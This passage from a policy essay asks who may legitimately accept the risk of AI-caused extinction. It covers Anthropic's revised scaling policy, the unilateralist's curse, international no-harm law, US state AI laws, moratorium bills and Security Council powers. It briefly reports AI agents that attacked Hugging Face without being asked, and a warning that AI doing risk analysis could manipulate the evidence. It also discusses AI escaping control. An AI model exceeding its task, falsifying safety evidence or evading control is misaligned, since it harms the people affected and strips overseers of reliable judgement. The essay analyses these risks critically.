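Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, appeared to place a real limit on the company's authority. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

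In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. In its current policy, the company acknowledges the change and writes that the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened.

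Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a model past its research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. The most worrying case is probably the one where a careless competitor is close behind. In that case Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

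The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word by changing the policy. They have a good case, since the earlier promise had no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic can answer that it always intended to revise the policy as it learned more. That is a fair defence against accusations of bad faith, but it also shows how little the public could rely on a promise that the company could withdraw when keeping it began to look burdensome.

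Later in the year, Anthropic did slow down, though it had no duty to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that a company can show some restraint on its own, but Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time.

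### The objection that no one voted for this

Critics can build much of their case from the executives' own statements. Torres imagines the head of a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop him. AI executives have said similar things about the whole world, and they continue their work. Torres overstates Amodei's estimate, saying he gave a 25% chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei gave that figure for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. The comparison doesn't depend on the exact number, though, since the authorities would also intervene if the chance of destroying North America were 5%.

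Torres also objects that the companies promise superintelligence will renew democracy but don't ask people beforehand whether to build it. If it goes badly wrong, people won't be able to vote on it later.

The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that decisions about AI should follow the old Roman principle that what touches all should be decided by all. She thinks voters can judge broad questions, though they shouldn't write technical rules. These questions include whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, and whether governments should enforce safety standards before a disaster or punish companies after one. She points out that governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which could also threaten humanity, instead of leaving those technologies to the people who developed them.

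Torres predicts that voters would probably end the whole project, but this argument holds even if most would approve it, because the companies went ahead without finding out what voters wanted.

### Customers and the law

One argument is that people consented to the risk when they began using the products. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and they signed up voluntarily.

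Samuel objects that many users know little about the costs of these systems, and that some use them only because they fear falling behind at work. These objections may be too broad, because they apply to email as well. Her better point is that someone who uses a chatbot to write a shopping list hasn't agreed to the building of a machine that surpasses humans at nearly everything. Similarly, buying electricity from a company doesn't mean you agree to live beside whatever reactor it builds next. Even if using a chatbot did count as consent, only users would have consented. Billions of people have never used one, and they face the same risk of extinction. ChatGPT's popularity is good evidence that people value it, and that evidence belongs in an estimate of AI's benefits.

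A company can also reply that the law allows whatever it does not forbid. This is often correct about legal permission, but it doesn't establish legitimacy. Legislators may leave something legal because they approve of it, because they haven't got round to banning it, or because somebody lobbied them. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safety rules, and that this group opposed other groups backed by OpenAI's investors. When companies and their backers spend this much to influence the law, gaps in it are poor evidence of what the public accepts.

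A company that fails to take reasonable care can be liable for the damage it causes, and Amodei wants new AI laws to leave that liability in place. But liability has the same gap as Nozick's rule of compensating only actual victims, because extinction would leave no one to compensate. Several American states have also added requirements, mostly about transparency.

The companies' leaders don't seem to rely much on this reply. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A company that believes this can hardly treat the current lack of such a body as permission.

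### Whether the most careful company should lead

Anthropic's main defence is that AI would be more dangerous without the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed, and that a careful company can make it very small. He thinks such a company can also improve its competitors. When someone chooses a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

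Amodei is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, and publishing safety methods that others can copy is useful. But he admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

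Suppose Anthropic's influence lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but the competition it adds deprives the world of a year of safety work that would have lowered the risk by six points. The strategy then raises the risk by one point overall. If the lost work would have lowered the risk by only two points, the strategy reduces the risk by three. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. Anthropic's estimate deserves some weight because its staff know the technology well, but they also have careers and a lot of money at stake.

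Any company can also believe that it is the careful one. Altman told Politico that he understood why some people want a single laboratory to hold the most dangerous AI and share the gains, but he called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports his worry that a handful of companies or people could control AI. The public has no procedure for choosing between his judgement and Amodei's.

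If Amodei is right about everything, he has shown that it is better for Anthropic to build advanced AI than for a careless company to do so, and this justifies taking part. A sober passenger may take the wheel from a drunk driver without asking everyone in the car, but he should then pull over if he can, and he doesn't gain the right to choose the destination. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but Anthropic would make that judgment too.

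### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each company decide alone is a problem even if every company is careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens if just one member wrongly thinks it is a good idea. A larger group is more likely to have at least one member who makes this mistake.

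Suppose five companies are each considering a dangerous step, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. The public therefore faces about four times the risk of error that a company would find by assessing only its own procedures.

Requiring agreement reduces this danger but makes safe steps easier to block. In the table, each company also has an assumed 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous.

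| Rule | A dangerous step goes ahead | A safe step does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well here because independent mistakes rarely coincide. But real companies hire each other's staff, read the same research and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. If they always did, every figure in the table would be 10%, and voting would achieve nothing. This is a reason to include people from outside the industry in the decision.

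The right rule also depends on whether it is worse to block a safe step or to allow a dangerous one. If Bostrom's figures on deaths from delay are even roughly right, blocking a safe step could lead to many deaths, but the companies can reconsider the step the following year. If a dangerous step could cause extinction, there is a strong case for requiring wide agreement before taking it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone and give more weight to the judgement of the others. The companies' frameworks come close to doing the opposite, because they allow a company to hold back less once a rival has gone ahead. The first company to take a dangerous step is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger, so a single mistake could loosen the restraints on all five.

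The companies can reply that if anyone can already download a rival's model that helps to design weapons, withholding a similar model protects people less. This is a good argument about misuse, but a weaker one about loss of control, because each new system might escape control even if the previous one did not.

### Calls to slow down and the lawsuit

Agreement among the companies would be an obvious remedy, and in September 2026 Amodei asked for something like it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the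 entire Internet. The incident was a small but real case of risk imposition, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test.

OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which promised stronger monitoring and security. Amodei's plan a month later had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman backed Amodei's call the same day and promised outside testers the same access.

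Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. A say in how people use a technology does not include a say in whether companies build it. Amodei had already taken a position on whether to keep building in his November essay, where he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

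Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

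Whether or not the subscribers win, their case shows that AI companies may need the government's permission to agree to slow down together, although any one of them can speed up without permission. There is good reason for laws against such agreements, because firms that agree to hold back a product usually harm their customers. But while the subscribers are suing as customers who want better chatbots, people who fear the product have no equally simple way to sue over the risk it poses to them. In November most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

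The companies continued to propose common rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI suggested that developers be required to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. It also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. Shared limits would reduce the unilateralist's curse if every developer kept to them, but unless a government adopted them, they would still be limits that the companies had proposed for themselves.

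### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the argument turned to whether people should keep making such decisions. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek, Amodei said, in effect, that the charge against him was "absurd" and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

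The employees' view has the same problem as the rest of the companies' case. A company can let AI make the company's own decisions, but it can't transfer authority over everyone else, because it has never had that authority. As Rost's discussion of expertise suggests, being better at deciding would not by itself give the AI that authority either. The employees' view still has some merit, because if an AI system made wiser decisions than any government, refusing its help could lead to avoidable deaths.

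Amodei distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Assessing the next model's safety looks like a task, but the result may determine what risk everyone faces. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The chief executive would still sign the Risk Report, but he might have no independent way to check it.

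## Whether one national government can accept the risk for other countries

A government has a better claim to accept a risk than a company does. Citizens elect a democratic government, and other states recognize even an unelected government as entitled to run its country. A government can inspect, license, fine or close the companies on its territory. Governments also routinely accept deadly risks for their citizens when they set speed limits, approve vaccines or license nuclear power stations.

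Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give nuclear power as an example of how to do this properly. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the study of technological risk. He thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate a risk and leave it to society's decision-makers to say how much is acceptable. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. An AI project with a 1% chance of killing everyone within a year would exceed that limit a hundredfold. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now make the decision Starr reserved for society. (They consider extinction from AI speculative, and think that talk of it has helped companies weaken ordinary safety standards, so they might not welcome this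 use of his figure.)

A government's authority comes from the people it governs. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%. Even if everyone in both countries agreed to the risk, nearly four-fifths of the people exposed would have had no say, contrary to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, describes a similar problem with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. One state could authorize their release, but the modified mosquitoes would spread to other countries.

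States already endanger foreigners in many ways without asking permission each time. International law on how much care states owe each other has been developing for most of a century.

### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. An arbitration tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such damage in another state. The tribunal limited this rule to cases where the consequences are serious and the evidence of damage is clear and convincing.

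The International Court of Justice traced the later history of this rule in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors, the court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. In 1996 it recognized a general duty to respect the environment of other states. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, it described this as a duty to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage.

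Several parts of the 2025 opinion would matter for AI if they applied to it. The court held that the more probable and serious a harm is, the more care a state must take. A state must regulate private companies as well as its own agencies, and it must not disregard plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the court found that states owe these climate duties to the international community as a whole. A country could therefore complain without showing that it had suffered more than others.

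Still, the no-harm rule is a duty to take care, and a state can fulfil it without anyone's consent. A government that did everything it reasonably could to make a project safe might not have broken the rule even if the project went wrong. Obeying the rule would make a government act more responsibly towards other countries, but it wouldn't mean that those countries had accepted the risk.

### Asking other states first

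The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft rules for the United Nations, tried to turn this general duty into a procedure. Its proposals, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), cover lawful activities that could cause significant harm in another country, including those with only a small chance of a disaster. Lawful activities that risk human extinction would seem to fit that description very well.

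If the articles applied to superintelligence, the United States would have to require government approval for any company project to develop it, including projects already under way. Before approving a project, the government would have to assess the possible harm abroad and send its assessment to every country, since all would likely be affected. It would then have to wait up to six months for replies, whereas Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Governments would also have to inform the public at risk and find out its views.

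Any of these states could then ask for consultations to seek a fair balance of the two sides' interests. A government that had received no notice could also start the process. Kenya, for example, could send the United States its reasons for concern, and if the United States denied that it had to notify anyone, it would have to explain why. During consultations, Kenya could ask the United States to suspend the project for a reasonable time, where appropriate.

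But if the talks failed, the United States could still approve the project, as long as it took the other states' interests into account. The International Law Commission (2001) states in its commentary that the affected countries have no veto. It also lets the state hosting the project withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, and a government could make that claim about much of the important information on a frontier model.

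This compromise is reasonable for a dam or a chemical plant. A country whose objection fails keeps its other legal rights and can seek compensation if the dam bursts. After human extinction, those rights would be worthless. Under the articles, the balance of interests includes whether the harm could be repaired, which gives objecting states a strong argument against a project that risks extinction. But the articles still leave the decision with the government that wants to go ahead.

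### Why the law on AI is uncertain

The 2001 articles are not binding. A United Nations introduction to them records that the General Assembly "took note" of them, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. They still have some influence, since the International Court of Justice cited their commentary in its climate opinion. The basic duty of prevention binds states even if they have signed no treaty.

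It is also unclear whether a court would find that the articles cover software. They apply only to harm from the "physical consequences" of an activity. In the commentary's example, the articles cover the danger that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because someone would first have to decide to use them. By this reasoning, a terrorist's use of an AI model to design a virus would probably fall outside the articles. An AI system that escaped human control is more like the accidental explosion, since no person would have decided to cause the harm. But a government could reply that the Commission had fumes and floods in mind, and that a computer program has no dangerous physical properties.

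The climate opinion has a similar limit. It concerns harm to the environment, and the judges could rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel documenting changes already under way. AI has no comparable scientific consensus. Sayapin adds that international law relies on tracing harm to someone's decision, which is hard when a system built in one country and running in several others does something its developers did not foresee. He proposes changing the law so that states have a continuous duty to look for such risks and treat some technologies as needing collective limits, regardless of what any one state consents to.

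Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that existing law already goes further and obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that incomplete science is not a reason for governments to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. A strong reading of the principle would require developers to show that their systems are safe before selling them, while a weaker reading allows governments to restrict a technology but doesn't oblige them to.

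Critics of such regulation reply that governments should wait until they know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and the threat is speculative. That is good advice for most new products, but it assumes that regulators will be able to correct a mistake later. These critics rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's attack on the precautionary principle, but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

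The argument from the right to life is harder to extend to people in other countries. Courts and monitoring bodies already hear human rights complaints, but the United States has long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights protects only people within its territory. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a country such as Kenya could have a good case against either but no court to hear it.

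### What existing AI laws allow

The United States has no federal system for licensing frontier models, so if the 2001 articles were binding on it, it would already be breaching their requirement for prior authorization. Several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't set a probability at which a company must stop. Each large developer must publish a framework setting out its own thresholds, and can be fined for not following it. A company whose framework openly tolerated a 5% chance of disaster could apparently comply with the law by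 following that framework.

California's legislature tried to go further with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it to bring the law closer to California's. "Unreasonable" is a vague standard, but it would have let a court overrule a company's judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

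| Law | Main duties of developers | Who decides how much catastrophic risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | The developer |
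| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Assess security and register before offering certain services to the public | No level set; regulators mainly control content |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits. Auditors can check whether a company has kept its promises, but they can't strengthen weak promises.

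The European Union comes closest to setting a limit. Druzin and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that its AI Act does not directly confront extinction. Since then, the EU has published a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. They write their own criteria, which they must justify. The Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act is concerned with systemic risks to the Union, so if the Commission accepted a risk, it would do so for about 450 million Europeans.

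China's 2023 rules give regulators more control over what reaches the public, but they exempt developers who don't offer their services to people in China. A Chinese company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to the rules. China has also published a framework on frontier risks, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The framework is a sign of concern about these risks, but it doesn't legally limit them.

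Developers can also be liable for carelessness. Under American law, they owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would go further and make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, as the law already does for unusually dangerous activities. This would give companies a stronger reason to be cautious, but it wouldn't forbid the activity that creates the risk. Foreign victims would find it especially hard to collect compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that researchers have paid far less attention to compensating people for harm from AI than to preventing it, and that rivalry between states is an obstacle to a global compensation system.

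### Attempts to refuse the risk

Some legislators want their governments to refuse the risk. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to their summary, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also require the United States to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

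The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. *Reason* magazine objected in November that this would criminalize AI that people already use. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted when the plan was announced that its support in Congress was unclear. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

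In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that Americans and "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. The summary of his bill includes no role in that decision for people outside the United States. Their exclusion matters little during the ban, which puts them in no new danger from AI, but it matters more after the pause. Once the agency had its rules, it would review advanced models and let some of them proceed, and people everywhere would bear the remaining risk. The 2001 articles call for both prior authorization and consultation, and the agency would provide only the authorization.

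The House of Lords (2026), Britain's unelected upper house, debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, argued that countries had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as turbulent. He also cited Baroness Warnock's committee, which proposed a 14-day limit for experiments on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Britain had settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and Hunt thought it could do so again.

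The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, was in force by 1989 and worked well long before 2009, when the last countries ratified it. Lord Clement-Jones cited the treaty but mistakenly said that every country had signed it within two years. The actual history is a more useful precedent, because a treaty on AI would also have to start with the few countries that matter most.

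Others liked the aim but doubted it was possible. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but saw no prospect of one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and instead supported a commission to investigate the ethics of superintelligence. He also wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, including the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by voluntary agreement.

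Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not commit to seeking a moratorium. She said that existing regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use, and that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive. Days later, in the House of Lords' *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), another minister said the government would legislate where necessary, without stifling innovation. A former Defence Secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, has since compared the threat to nuclear war and called for a prohibition.

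### If a rival would do it anyway

Lord Markham gave the House of Lords the most common reason for a government to accept the risk. He worried about superintelligence built in the West, but he worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted its own development. Nuclear weapons have spread even though they need large, visible facilities, and he thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide. He also thought that whoever built it first would probably take everything.

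His examples are weak. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, so al-Qaeda is very unlikely to be first. The argument applies much better to the United States and China, which both have companies close to leading the field. It may also get stronger with time, since Druzin and colleagues think the barriers to building dangerous AI are falling fast.

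The argument for going first depends on how the rival would respond. Suppose a government believes that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction if its own companies built it and 20% if its rival's did. If the rival is certain to build it unless someone else does so first, going first cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. But the rival may be racing partly out of fear. If there is only a 40% chance that it would go ahead after the government held back, holding back carries a risk of 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, which is lower than the 10% risk of going first. The two options are equally risky if that chance is 50%. Going first may also fail to stop the rival. If both countries build superintelligence and the two risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

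The rival can do the same calculation and will probably also believe that its own companies are the careful ones. Each government would then conclude that it had to hurry because of the other. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that the United States developed strict safety limits for nuclear systems during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition with a dangerous rival does not require abandoning such limits.

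People in other countries have a further objection. If Markham is right that the winner takes everything, Kenya and Brazil would lose everything too. An American government that risked human extinction to win could say it was protecting Americans, but it could hardly claim to be acting for Kenyans, who might prefer that nobody entered the race.

International law allows a state to plead necessity when it breaks a rule. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of other states or of the international community. An act that risked everyone's survival would have great difficulty meeting the second condition. A government could argue that it was lowering the total risk, but it would have to show that no less dangerous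 option would have worked.

A mutual halt is the obvious alternative. Markham was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, and Hunt had asked for an international one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts how this might work. Each country would ban superintelligence on its own territory and accept verification, and only members could own the chips and factories that might lead to it, under international supervision. No state has adopted the agreement, and verification might fail. But GCSP reports that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks of AI, which makes such a deal more plausible than it once seemed. A government that says its rival leaves it no choice should be able to explain what terms it offered and why the rival rejected them.

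## Whether United Nations bodies could authorize or forbid the risk

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, which govern nearly everyone alive. If one government cannot accept a risk for the rest of the world, perhaps all governments together can. The UN's founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, gives broad powers to the General Assembly and the Security Council, either of which might make such a decision.

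### What the General Assembly can do

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost anything and decides important questions by a two-thirds majority. But its resolutions are only recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. A vote to ban superintelligence would not require any company to stop work, and any state could still forbid building it at home even if the Assembly voted in favour.

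The Assembly's recommendations are sometimes effective. In 1991 it called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets, which kill dolphins and turtles along with the fish. The main fishing fleets stopped using them within a few years, partly because the United States threatened trade sanctions. A 2005 declaration against human cloning had much less effect. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain immediately said it would continue its research on cloned embryos. The driftnet resolution had general agreement and a powerful country willing to enforce it against others. A resolution on superintelligence would have to be enforced by the most powerful countries against their own companies.

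Assembly votes can also be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. In 1961 the Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons contrary to the Charter, by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that such resolutions did not prove a legal ban, because so many states had opposed them or abstained. A divided vote on AI would be weak evidence of a legal ban for the same reason.

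The Assembly's most useful power may be its ability to ask the court for an advisory opinion, because no state can veto the request. It requested the nuclear opinion and the 2025 climate opinion. It could ask what states owe each other when companies on their territory put all of humanity at risk. The answer would not be binding, but it could clarify whether the no-harm rule applies to AI.

An Assembly vote is a crude measure of what humanity wants. The 129 smallest member states make up two-thirds of the membership but have less than a tenth of the world's population, so they could outvote countries with more than seven billion people.

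### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two years. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order every state to act and impose sanctions or authorize force against those that refuse. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it.

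The Security Council can act on threats other than war. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a similar argument that France made about AI in September. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it gives more people access to expertise that could help them make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. The wording of the Charter would probably not stop the five permanent members from acting against a risk of extinction if they wanted to.

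The Council usually deals with particular countries and crises, but it has sometimes made general rules. The best precedent for AI is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. The Council feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and existing treaties mostly dealt with governments. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit private groups from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control the materials needed for them. It has no end date and binds even states that never joined the relevant treaties.

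Several governments objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest. Pakistan, then an elected member, raised this concern during the negotiations but voted for the resolution. The objection is reasonable, since a state can normally refuse to sign a treaty. But the alternative was to wait years for a treaty that the most dangerous countries might not join.

A similar resolution could require every state to prohibit private companies from building superintelligence. But copying Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or organization "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. An AI company with a government licence could claim to be acting under lawful authority, and a government's own project would fall outside the rule. The permanent members also gave up very little under Resolution 1540,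 since all five had nuclear weapons in 2004 and kept them. A ban on superintelligence would require at least two of them to stop something their own companies are doing now.

### Whether the Council could permit the risk

In 1990 the Security Council authorized a coalition of states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. This permission made a legal difference because the Charter generally prohibits force. No comparable rule clearly prohibits superintelligence, so a resolution permitting it would change little in law unless a ban came first.

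Such a resolution probably could not change much morally either. Under the Charter, the Council acts on behalf of the member states, so its authority comes from them. A government can give the Council the power to keep the peace, and it may be able to give it the power to forbid dangerous work. But if no government is entitled to accept a risk of extinction for its own people and their descendants, none can give the Council the power to accept it. The states that joined the UN in 1945 did not agree to this risk by joining, because nobody had thought of it then.

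The Council would have a better case for permitting the risk if a race were already under way. It could order every project to stop except one, which inspectors from many countries would monitor. That project would still put people at some risk, but less than the race would, so a government could defend the exemption as the safest option available. But if the five permanent members could agree to stop every project but one, they could probably agree to stop that one too. They would then have to justify the exemption by its benefits, as a developer does now.

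Any permission should also expire. The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could block. They lasted until 2003. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". If the Council gave an AI project open-ended permission and the safety evidence then got worse, a permanent member hosting the project could veto any attempt to withdraw it. If the permission lapsed every six months unless the Council renewed it, any permanent member worried about safety could end it by vetoing the renewal.

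### Buchanan and Keohane's test

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought the consent of states was not enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often can't realistically refuse. They also thought it unreasonable to demand a global democracy, which does not exist. Their standard has several parts and requires more than state consent but less than global democracy.

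A legitimate body must have the continuing consent of democratic states. The UN as a whole has it, since nearly every democracy remains a member. Democracies consent more grudgingly to the Security Council's present form. India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have sought permanent seats for decades, which would require an amendment ratified by all five permanent members. Democracies would probably accept a Council ban on superintelligence if most of them supported it. If the Council permitted building it and most democracies objected, their UN membership would be a poor substitute for their consent.

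The body must also be morally acceptable at a minimum, which for Buchanan and Keohane means that it doesn't persistently violate the least controversial human rights. A body that banned the risk would easily meet this standard unless states enforced the ban brutally. A body that permitted the risk is harder to judge. If it knowingly approved a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would fail if imposing that chance violates the right to life, but it might pass if the right isn't violated, perhaps because the alternative was a 10% chance.

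A third requirement is comparative benefit, meaning the body must provide something people could not get as well without it. Only the Council can bind every state at once, but this helps only if its members can agree. Buchanan and Keohane think a body's legitimacy is in doubt when a feasible alternative would do significantly better, so a working treaty between the United States and China would weaken the Council's claim to decide.

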